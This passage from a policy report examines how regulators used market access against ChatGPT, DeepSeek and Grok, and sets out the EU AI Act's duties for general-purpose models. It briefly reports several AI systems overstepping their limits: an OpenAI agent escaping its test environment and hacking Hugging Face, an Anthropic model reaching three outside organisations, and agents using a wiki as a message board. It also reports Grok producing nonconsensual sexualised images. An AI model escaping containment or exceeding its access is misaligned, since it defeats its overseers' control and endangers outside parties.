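| Grok, Malaysia | Block, January 11, 2026 | 12 days | Same limits | Partly worldwide |
| Grok, Philippines | Block, mid-January 2026 | About a week | Same limits, plus a promise to remove image-manipulation tools | Unclear for the promise |

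### ChatGPT leaves Italy and comes back

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the Garante objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages properly, and that ChatGPT produced false statements. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

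On April 3, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its executives spoke to the Garante's members by video. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine demands. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, and the Garante would suspend the ban as soon as it did.

Most of the seven demands concerned training data. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to this use and have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It could no longer use its contract with users to justify training on their conversations, and had to rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", a ground that gives users a right to object. It also had to ask users in Italy for their age. The other two demands, a plan for proper age verification and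 an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). The Garante had required the new tools only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its training opt-out form to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On April 25, OpenAI had also given users worldwide a setting that kept their new conversations out of training. Italy may have hastened that change, but OpenAI also had business customers worried about confidentiality.

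OpenAI had good reason to accept the offer. The demands were specific and fairly easy to meet, and the Garante had promised in writing to suspend the ban once the company met them. Other European authorities were opening their own inquiries, so OpenAI could have lost access to much more than the Italian market if it refused. In the rule given earlier, r was close to 1 and C was small.

OpenAI seems to have been less diligent about its remaining obligations once ChatGPT returned. In November 2024, long after restoring access, the Garante fined it €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the media campaign, according to PPC Land (2026), a site that covers digital marketing. The United States similarly risked a company not following through when it removed Sandvine from the Entity List before Sandvine had left Egypt.

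The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as one in February 2024. The court held that the Irish regulator then became the lead authority, so the Garante could no longer decide the case. An appeal was still possible in June.

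AI-Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that DeepSeek could use the same reasoning. If it opened an EU office shortly before a national authority fined it, the fine might be overturned, and the office's home country might have no power over DeepSeek's earlier conduct. A fine imposed 19 months after the original order and later overturned is a weak threat. The temporary ban, by contrast, led to changes in ChatGPT within a month. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also credits the regulator's intervention, rather than the fine, with the changes.

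### DeepSeek denies that EU law applies

The Garante asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025 what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still reach the website and that registered users could still log in. On January 30 it banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy.

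The order differed from the first one against OpenAI in ways that gave DeepSeek less reason to negotiate. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the ban "definitive", although the Garante left room for further decisions after its investigation. The order lists DeepSeek's violations, including an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of an EU representative. It does not specify which changes would end the ban. However, OpenAI received a list of required changes only after offering to cooperate, so DeepSeek might have received one too if it had done the same.

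In February 2025 DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy. In May the Greek data protection authority ordered the company to appoint an EU representative, which it did a week later. But the Italian ban was still in force in March 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

DeepSeek's website remained accessible from Italy after the ban, according to AGCM (2025), which comes from a separate investigation by the Italian competition authority (AGCM). On December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the ban, AGCM officials greeted the chatbot in Italian and it replied. DeepSeek had voluntarily withdrawn its app from the app stores, but it seems to have kept many of the benefits of access without meeting the Garante's requirements.

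### DeepSeek accepts South Korea's terms

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also wrote to DeepSeek in January 2025. On January 31, two days after denying that EU law applied to it, the company admitted to the PIPC that it had not taken South Korean privacy law into account. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while making improvements, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company agreed. The app left South Korean app stores on February 15, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

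The PIPC found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without telling users or asking for their consent. DeepSeek said it used Volcano for security and to improve the service. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the text of the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on April 10. DeepSeek had also appointed a local representative, introduced an age check and fixed some security flaws. In March it added a way for users to keep their prompts out of training, which Christakis and Raj say was still missing from the European version in January 2026.

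Downloads resumed on April 28, four days after the PIPC published its findings and before it had confirmed every fix. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* quotes an official saying the PIPC could not yet verify whether Volcano's copies of the prompts had been deleted. The Sun Malaysia reported that the PIPC told reporters DeepSeek was free to return once it had at least partly followed the recommendations.

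South Korea kept some control afterwards. DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendations gave them the same legal force as a correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The company had to report on how it carried them out, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections a year.

### Why DeepSeek answered differently

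Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek took the PIPC's threats more seriously. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the PIPC had earlier ordered the deletion of an AI model to punish an illegal transfer of data to China in a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay. Losing a model would hurt a developer more than losing some downloads. DeepSeek may also have learned from the Italian ban, since it sent its contrite reply to South Korea a day later.

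Christakis and Raj also point to South Korea's rules on local representatives, and suggest that DeepSeek may have valued the South Korean market more than any single European one. The rules explain little, because South Korea strengthened them only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had named its representative. The market explanation is plausible, but they give no sales or user figures to support it.

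How much DeepSeek would have had to change may better explain its responses. It complied when an authority wanted a new policy, a setting or a representative, but not when compliance might have meant moving its servers. South Korea allowed DeepSeek to keep sending personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States if it disclosed this and let users refuse. The Garante, however, treated storage in China as a violation in itself. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, bring the transfers into line with EU law or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these. The authority then asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app, but they left it in their stores.

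DeepSeek also kept growing elsewhere despite its exclusion from Europe. Christakis and Raj report that its worldwide downloads rose 960% in the nine months after the R1 release, and that it had high market shares in countries such as China, Belarus and Russia. DeepSeek therefore had less of its future at stake in Europe than OpenAI had when the Garante acted against ChatGPT. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, so it may also have neglected some regulators because it lacked the staff to answer them.

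### A second Italian regulator gets an agreement

DeepSeek's dealings with AGCM show that it was willing to cooperate with at least one Italian regulator. AGCM opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its models can hallucinate, or invent facts. The company's only notice was in English and said that answers were "for reference only". In September it offered binding commitments through a law firm in Milan, and AGCM accepted them on December 16.

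AGCM could make DeepSeek an attractive offer, because the law let it close the case without finding that the company had done anything wrong. In return, DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page and a third in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also promised to translate its terms of use. AGCM called this the first country-specific version of the site. DeepSeek had 90 days to make the changes, and AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reported in April that the warnings were in place.

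DeepSeek also promised to filter low-quality material out of its training data and to reduce hallucinations through further training on specialised questions and answers. These changes to the models would affect users everywhere. AGCM welcomed them, though it thought the warnings alone would have resolved the case. AGCM set no target for the number of hallucinations and no test for measuring them, so this promise is harder to check than the banner, which anyone in Italy can see. DeepSeek would probably have tried to make its models more accurate anyway.

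The agreement did not lift the Garante's ban. One Italian authority had arranged better warnings for DeepSeek's Italian users, while another still prohibited the service from processing their data. This gave DeepSeek less reason to satisfy either authority, because neither alone could offer it full access to the country.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

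Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026 and demanded an explanation from X. Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day. It had already sent notices to X and xAI, and said their replies relied too heavily on users reporting bad images. It promised to keep the block in place until the companies had effective safeguards. The Philippines ordered its own block a few days later, citing the danger to children. None of the three countries blocked X itself, and people could get around the Grok blocks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location.

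X had begun to limit the feature before the first block. On January 9 it let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account on X, which critics said merely put a price on the abuse. On January 14 it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user worldwide. It also said it would block users from creating such images in places where they were illegal.

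The three governments restored access in response to these changes and further assurances, without announcing a test that Grok had to pass. The Philippines announced on January 21 that Grok would return because xAI had promised to remove image-manipulation tools that raised concerns about child safety. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after its regulator said X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access on February 1, after receiving a letter from X describing the steps it had taken. Indonesian officials said they would block Grok again if they found new violations.

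### How much the three blocks achieved

The timing makes it hard to credit the blocks with X's main changes. X's first restriction came before any of the blocks, and its January 14 announcement came before the Philippine one. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have influenced that announcement, but so could pressure from other governments. In early January, India had given X 72 hours to deal with the images. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and British ministers threatened tougher laws. California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14, and EU regulators were also considering action. The threat of prosecution and fines in large markets probably mattered more to X than a few weeks without Grok in three countries.

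The blocks' clearest effect was to get the companies to engage with national governments. Malaysia had already found their written replies inadequate, and Indonesia and the Philippines got specific assurances before they restored access. Those assurances may have added little to what X had already announced for everyone.

Reuters tested whether the changes held. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked the Grok chatbot to sexualise them, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. The samples were small, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed its policy or its model in between. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

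The reporters were not in South-East Asia, so their results do not prove that X broke its promises there. They found that Grok's public account had largely stopped producing such images, but the private chatbot still produced them. By the second round of tests, Malaysia had already restored access and the Philippines had announced that it would, although officials in both countries could have repeated the tests themselves in an afternoon.

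### What regulators asked about training and safety

Most of the changes that restored access were to privacy notices, age questions and the images a chatbot would produce, but some demands concerned training. Italy made OpenAI change its legal basis for training on users' conversations, South Korea pressed DeepSeek to let users opt out, and Italy's competition authority, AGCM, accepted DeepSeek's promise about how it would filter its data. Ireland's data protection regulator went further in August 2024, when it asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the same regulator persuaded Meta to postpone similar training for almost a year.

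These interventions dealt with whose data a company could use and how accurate its answers should be. Officials in these cases did not ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, demand that outside experts test it before release, or ask how well the developer protected its model weights from theft. Privacy and consumer authorities have no general mandate to regulate such risks, and the communications ministries were responding to images that people had already seen. The absence of these demands is therefore not evidence that developers would have refused them.

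Checking compliance would also have been harder. A regulator can check for a warning banner by opening the website and measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests by sending it some, but it cannot tell from outside whether a company has filtered its training data or secured its weights. Even a much simpler check was difficult for South Korea's PIPC, which let downloads resume before it could confirm that one company had deleted prompts written by another company's users.

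## The EU AI Act as a condition of selling in Europe

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The authorities that restricted ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok could not. The Act also sets out in advance what a developer must do to sell a model in the EU, whereas Italy set its terms for ChatGPT only after blocking it.

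### Duties that come with the European market

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this clause in place. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, a cloud service or another company's app. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator in 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market, although Italians could still open its website, and that defence would be hard to sustain under the AI Act.

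Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests, and the Commission can add a model below this threshold that it considers equally capable.

| Duty | Models covered | Open-source exemption |
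|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | All general-purpose models | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Inform companies that build on the model | All | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | All from developers outside the EU | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Have a copyright policy | All | No |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | No |
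| Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will | Systemic risk | No |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | No |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Systemic risk | No |
| Protect the model and its hardware from theft | Systemic risk | No |

The best-known Chinese open models of 2025 probably escaped the extra duties. A common rule of thumb puts training at

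operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek built R1 on a model called V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, with 32 billion parameters per token and 23 trillion tokens, comes to about 4.4 × 10^24. Both R1 and GLM-4.5 have permissive open licences. Unless the Commission designates them, their developers owe little more than a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and have until August 2027 to provide them because both models came out before the duties began. Newer models may well cross the line.

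Unless the exemption applies, a developer outside the EU needs an authorised representative there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This role is separate from that of the privacy representative DeepSeek named in 2025.

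### Fines, recalls and binding promises

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan (roughly €90 million), so its maximum fine would be €15 million, about a sixth of its revenue. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

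Losing the EU market would cost a large developer more than a fine would. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year's sales there are worth almost seven times the maximum fine. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. But the penalty for ignoring such a request is also a fine, which is difficult to collect from a company with no offices, customers or bank accounts in Europe. A recall also would not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

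The same article lets the AI Office bargain with a developer by opening a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Italy's competition authority made a similar deal with DeepSeek over chatbot warnings, but the Commission could use this procedure to address the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. Zhipu has no comparable way to get off the US Entity List.

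### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

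The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This should cover the ChatGPT and Grok services as well as the models they run on.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Many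 had published only sketchy training-data summaries or none, a year after the duty to publish them began.

Some leading developers received no request at first because they were already talking to the European Commission. The Commission calls such informal talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Developers that cooperate therefore have an easier time, though outsiders can't see what they concede.

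Relations became tenser after a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got out of control. Cornelißen reported that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get "their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

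The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that it may therefore not cover agents that escape during tests. However, the Commission's FAQ lists development among the sources of systemic risk that developers must address. If the lawyers are right, Europe has little say over dangerous experiments on unreleased models, even though it can set conditions on the models that reach its market.

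The Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules by early December, but there are signs that developers take the rules seriously. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could compel it to, Agence Europe reported, so the threat of fines was probably not its only reason for cooperating.

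### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to write a framework for managing the most severe risks, send the AI Office a report on each model before launch and, in most cases, let outside experts test it. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

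Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has since shrunk to 21, but it still includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite complaining that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It said that other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Its choice shows that a developer hostile to much of the Code could still accept its safety measures. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

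No Chinese developer, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, appears on the list. Their reasons are not public. Some of their models may fall below the threshold for systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter would not apply to those models. The developers may also earn too little in Europe to want a closer relationship with its regulators.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code of Practice loses fairly little, because the same legal duties apply whether or not it signs. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. It mainly gives up simpler paperwork and the leniency that the AI Office promised signatories until August 2026.

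### What developers published after the Code

Safety documents that exist only because of the Code are hard to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published frameworks for dangerous capabilities well before it. The Code also lets companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office confidentially, and requires a public summary only where it would help assess or reduce systemic risks.

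xAI offers the most suggestive timing. It released a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline in May for a final version, which it published on August 20, about three weeks after agreeing to sign the safety chapter. Google changed its framework that September, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The Code had named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk two months earlier, but Google credited its own research.

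In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Six had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed part of it, and the other five, including Meta and Nvidia, had not signed. Mistral, which is based in the EU, had signed the whole Code, but METR did not count it among the companies with a published policy.

Later documents are even harder to attribute to Europe, because a California law has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. But where the Code did influence a framework, the effect should extend beyond Europe, because these frameworks govern how a company tests and secures a model, and the same model usually serves customers everywhere.

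### Products that reached Europe late

Some companies have responded to European rules by launching later in the EU or not launching there at all. The table gives examples from the public record.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, in the US and Britain | July 2023 | Under 4 months | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator |
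| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023, in the US and Britain | May 2024 | 10 months | No detailed explanation |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023, in the US | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy rules on training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The EU's competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024, in the US and elsewhere | February 2025 | Under 3 months | No detailed explanation |

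All of these delays ended before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The companies that gave reasons blamed privacy or competition law, so the table is poor evidence that the AI Act itself keeps products out. It does show that a developer can serve the rest of the world while it decides what to do about Europe. More recently, OpenAI left the European Economic Area and Britain out of the January 2026 launch of ChatGPT Health. Stricter rules on medical data were one likely reason.

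Meta went further with its open models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which can interpret images as well as text, because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, though Europeans could still use products that others built with those models. Llama 4 carried the same restriction in April 2025, and it applied to the whole family because every model was multimodal. Several of the Chinese company Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models also exclude the EU, and some of these exclude Britain and South Korea too.

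Excluding the EU in a licence can change who is responsible for a model, though it does not stop anyone from downloading the files. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the developer's duties. That company may be a small firm that has never seen the training data. The clause can therefore protect the developer and discourage European businesses from using the model, without making the model any safer.

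### Do European rules spread to the rest of the world?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide even though no one outside Europe requires them to. A car or chemical maker may find it cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to run separate production lines. In her account, the effect depends on five conditions. The market must be large, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules. The rules must be strict and must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. The company must also find it impractical to split its product by region.

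The last condition depends on relative costs. Suppose a developer would pay €20 million a year to apply a European rule to its customers elsewhere and €50 million to maintain a separate European version. It will apply the rule everywhere. If a location filter can limit the rule to Europe for €1 million, customers elsewhere will not benefit. The developer can also leave Europe if complying would cost more than its profits there.

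AI meets the first condition reasonably well, since the EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers, although DeepSeek's growth elsewhere shows that a developer can manage without much of that market. The second is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, but Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A European Commission panel of outside scientists supports them, and it held a special meeting on loss of control in October 2026. The rules are stricter than US federal law, and European consumers can't move to escape them.

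Developers can follow some EU rules only in Europe more easily than others. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would train a separate one for Europe. A company that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons can use the results in every market, and it would struggle to protect the model's weights from theft only in Europe. Rules on training, testing and security will therefore probably affect what developers do elsewhere too. Privacy settings, warning banners and filters on image editing are easy to confine to one region, as Italy found when OpenAI offered its training objection form only in Europe.

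Researchers who studied an early draft of the Act disagreed about how much it would shape products sold outside the EU. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected at least parts of it to do so, and thought large American companies were among the most likely to comply worldwide. Alex Engler (2022), in *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect*, argued that companies would instead adapt many systems to local rules. Both wrote before the Act's provisions on general-purpose models were final. The evidence since then is mixed, with frameworks that cover a model worldwide but launches that differ by country.

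### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tried to make the Commission more cautious about regulating American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology firms. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that kept such digital rules.

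These threats can weaken the Act even if they never change its text. A developer that expects Washington to protect it may hope to keep its European customers without complying, which raises n in the rule given earlier. It is hard to tell whether the threats have weakened the Act so far. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers, went ahead on schedule.

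The Commission has also continued to act against American companies. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for reasons unrelated to AI. Later that month the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and four other Europeans. Within five weeks of the bans, the Commission opened another case against X, over Grok.

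### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

The Commission opened its Grok investigation on January 26, 2026, in response to the sexualised images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used the Digital Services Act. The Commission's AI Act powers over model developers were still six months away. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models. Ireland's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry in February.

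X had already announced its main restrictions by then, so the investigation can't have caused them. The Commission may still have influenced them, because it had ordered X on January 8 to preserve documents about Grok.

The scandal had a clearer effect on the law. EU legislators used the Omnibus to add two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibitions, bringing the total to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people who haven't consented. The ban covers the many small "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs, wherever their makers are based. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing it in Grok's case, because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model and because X is a very large platform.

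The ban is three days old, so it is too early to know how companies will respond. An app that only does nudification has nothing to sell in Europe if it complies, so its maker will probably either block Europeans or ignore the law. X has more to lose, but it can easily limit the change to Europe. It said in January that it would block some images only where they are illegal. Researchers could test whether the ban protects anyone outside Europe by sending Grok the same requests from Paris and from Houston.

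## Could conditional access shape foreign frontier AI developers?

No government has yet made a foreign frontier AI developer's market access conditional on a costly safety measure for long enough to see the result. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on frontier models for only four months. The earlier cases contain parts of such a bargain.

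| Case | Lever | Revenue or inputs exposed | Home state | Stated way back? | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO | Entity List | Not known | Israel cut export markets but lobbied for removal | No | Lost chances to refinance or sell | Pegasus attacks on activists |
| Intellexa | Entity List, then financial sanctions | Not known | Greece prosecuted executives | Only the general petition process | Three people cut ties, according to the Treasury | Customers in at least four countries |
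| Sandvine | Entity List | Chips and servers for many products | Canada largely passive | Yes, worked out with officials | Left more than 50 countries, by its own account | Machines already sold |
| Hikvision | Entity List and sales bans | Under 30% of revenue from abroad; reliance on US parts not known | Chinese state group controls it | No | Ended Xinjiang contracts after five years | Surveillance work elsewhere in China |
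| Zhipu | Entity List | Chips; most sales are in China | Chinese cities invested | No | More use of Chinese chips | No published safety framework |
| DeepSeek, US | Federal procurement ban | Not known | China threatened countermeasures | No | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Ban on using Italians' data | Not known | No known role | No | Privacy policy, EU representative | Storage in China |
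| DeepSeek, South Korea | Halt to downloads | Not known | No known role | Yes | Training opt-out, fewer data transfers | Some data still goes to China |
| OpenAI, Italy | Ban on using Italians' data | Not known | No known role | Yes | Privacy notice, objection forms | Media campaign, according to the regulator |
| xAI, South-East Asia | Blocks on Grok | Not known | No known role | Only in general terms | Limits on editing photographs, some before the blocks | Private chatbot still made sexualised images |
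| Frontier developers, EU | AI Act | Varies | US threatened tariffs over digital rules | Yes, in law | Possibly xAI's safety framework | No Chinese developer signed the Code |

The biggest gap is in the exposure column, because most of these firms have no good public figures for what they earned or bought in the countries that restricted them. It is also unclear whether the Chinese or US government intervened privately in the chatbot disputes, and the US order against DeepSeek is too recent to judge.

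The decision rule given earlier explains much of the remaining difference in how firms responded. A firm reforms if (r − n) × V > C, where V is the value of access, C is the cost of reform, and r and n are the chances of regaining access with and without reform. Sandvine, OpenAI and, in South Korea, DeepSeek knew what officials wanted, so r was high, and all three made changes within months. Officials never gave NSO, Hikvision or Zhipu terms for regaining access. Of those three, only Hikvision is known to have ended the work that officials complained about, and it took five years.

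Clear terms can't fully explain why companies complied, because the demands on OpenAI and DeepSeek also cost little to meet. Only Sandvine made a very expensive change, and it could hardly build its products without American parts. Officials may also offer terms mainly to firms they expect to accept. There are too few cases to separate these explanations, and in none did a Chinese AI developer face a costly demand with clear terms.

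### What a conditional access rule could require

Suppose the United States wanted to make such an offer. The rule described here is hypothetical, but most of its parts come from existing laws, bills or settlements.

It would apply to any developer, American or foreign, that offers Americans one of the most capable models, whether as a paid service, through another company's servers or as a download. A computing threshold alone would miss important models. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. By the estimates given earlier, DeepSeek's V3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 each used less than 5% of that.

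The rule therefore needs a second trigger based on what a model can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, can measure this for any open model it downloads. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI has compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks and its own programming test. Adding a minimum revenue requirement would be a mistake because, as *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, it can exempt a large developer with no revenue yet, such as Safe Superintelligence.

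A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework that names the dangerous abilities it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. This is the least controversial condition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares existing laws on them in California, New York and Illinois.

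Outside experts would also have to test each major model before release, including a version without its safeguards. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that a developer controls, because users can remove them after downloading the model. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the US government models with few or no guardrails. A Chinese developer is unlikely to do the same, but it might accept a licensed private tester from a third country that works on the developer's own machines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may similarly insist that auditors conduct reviews at its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

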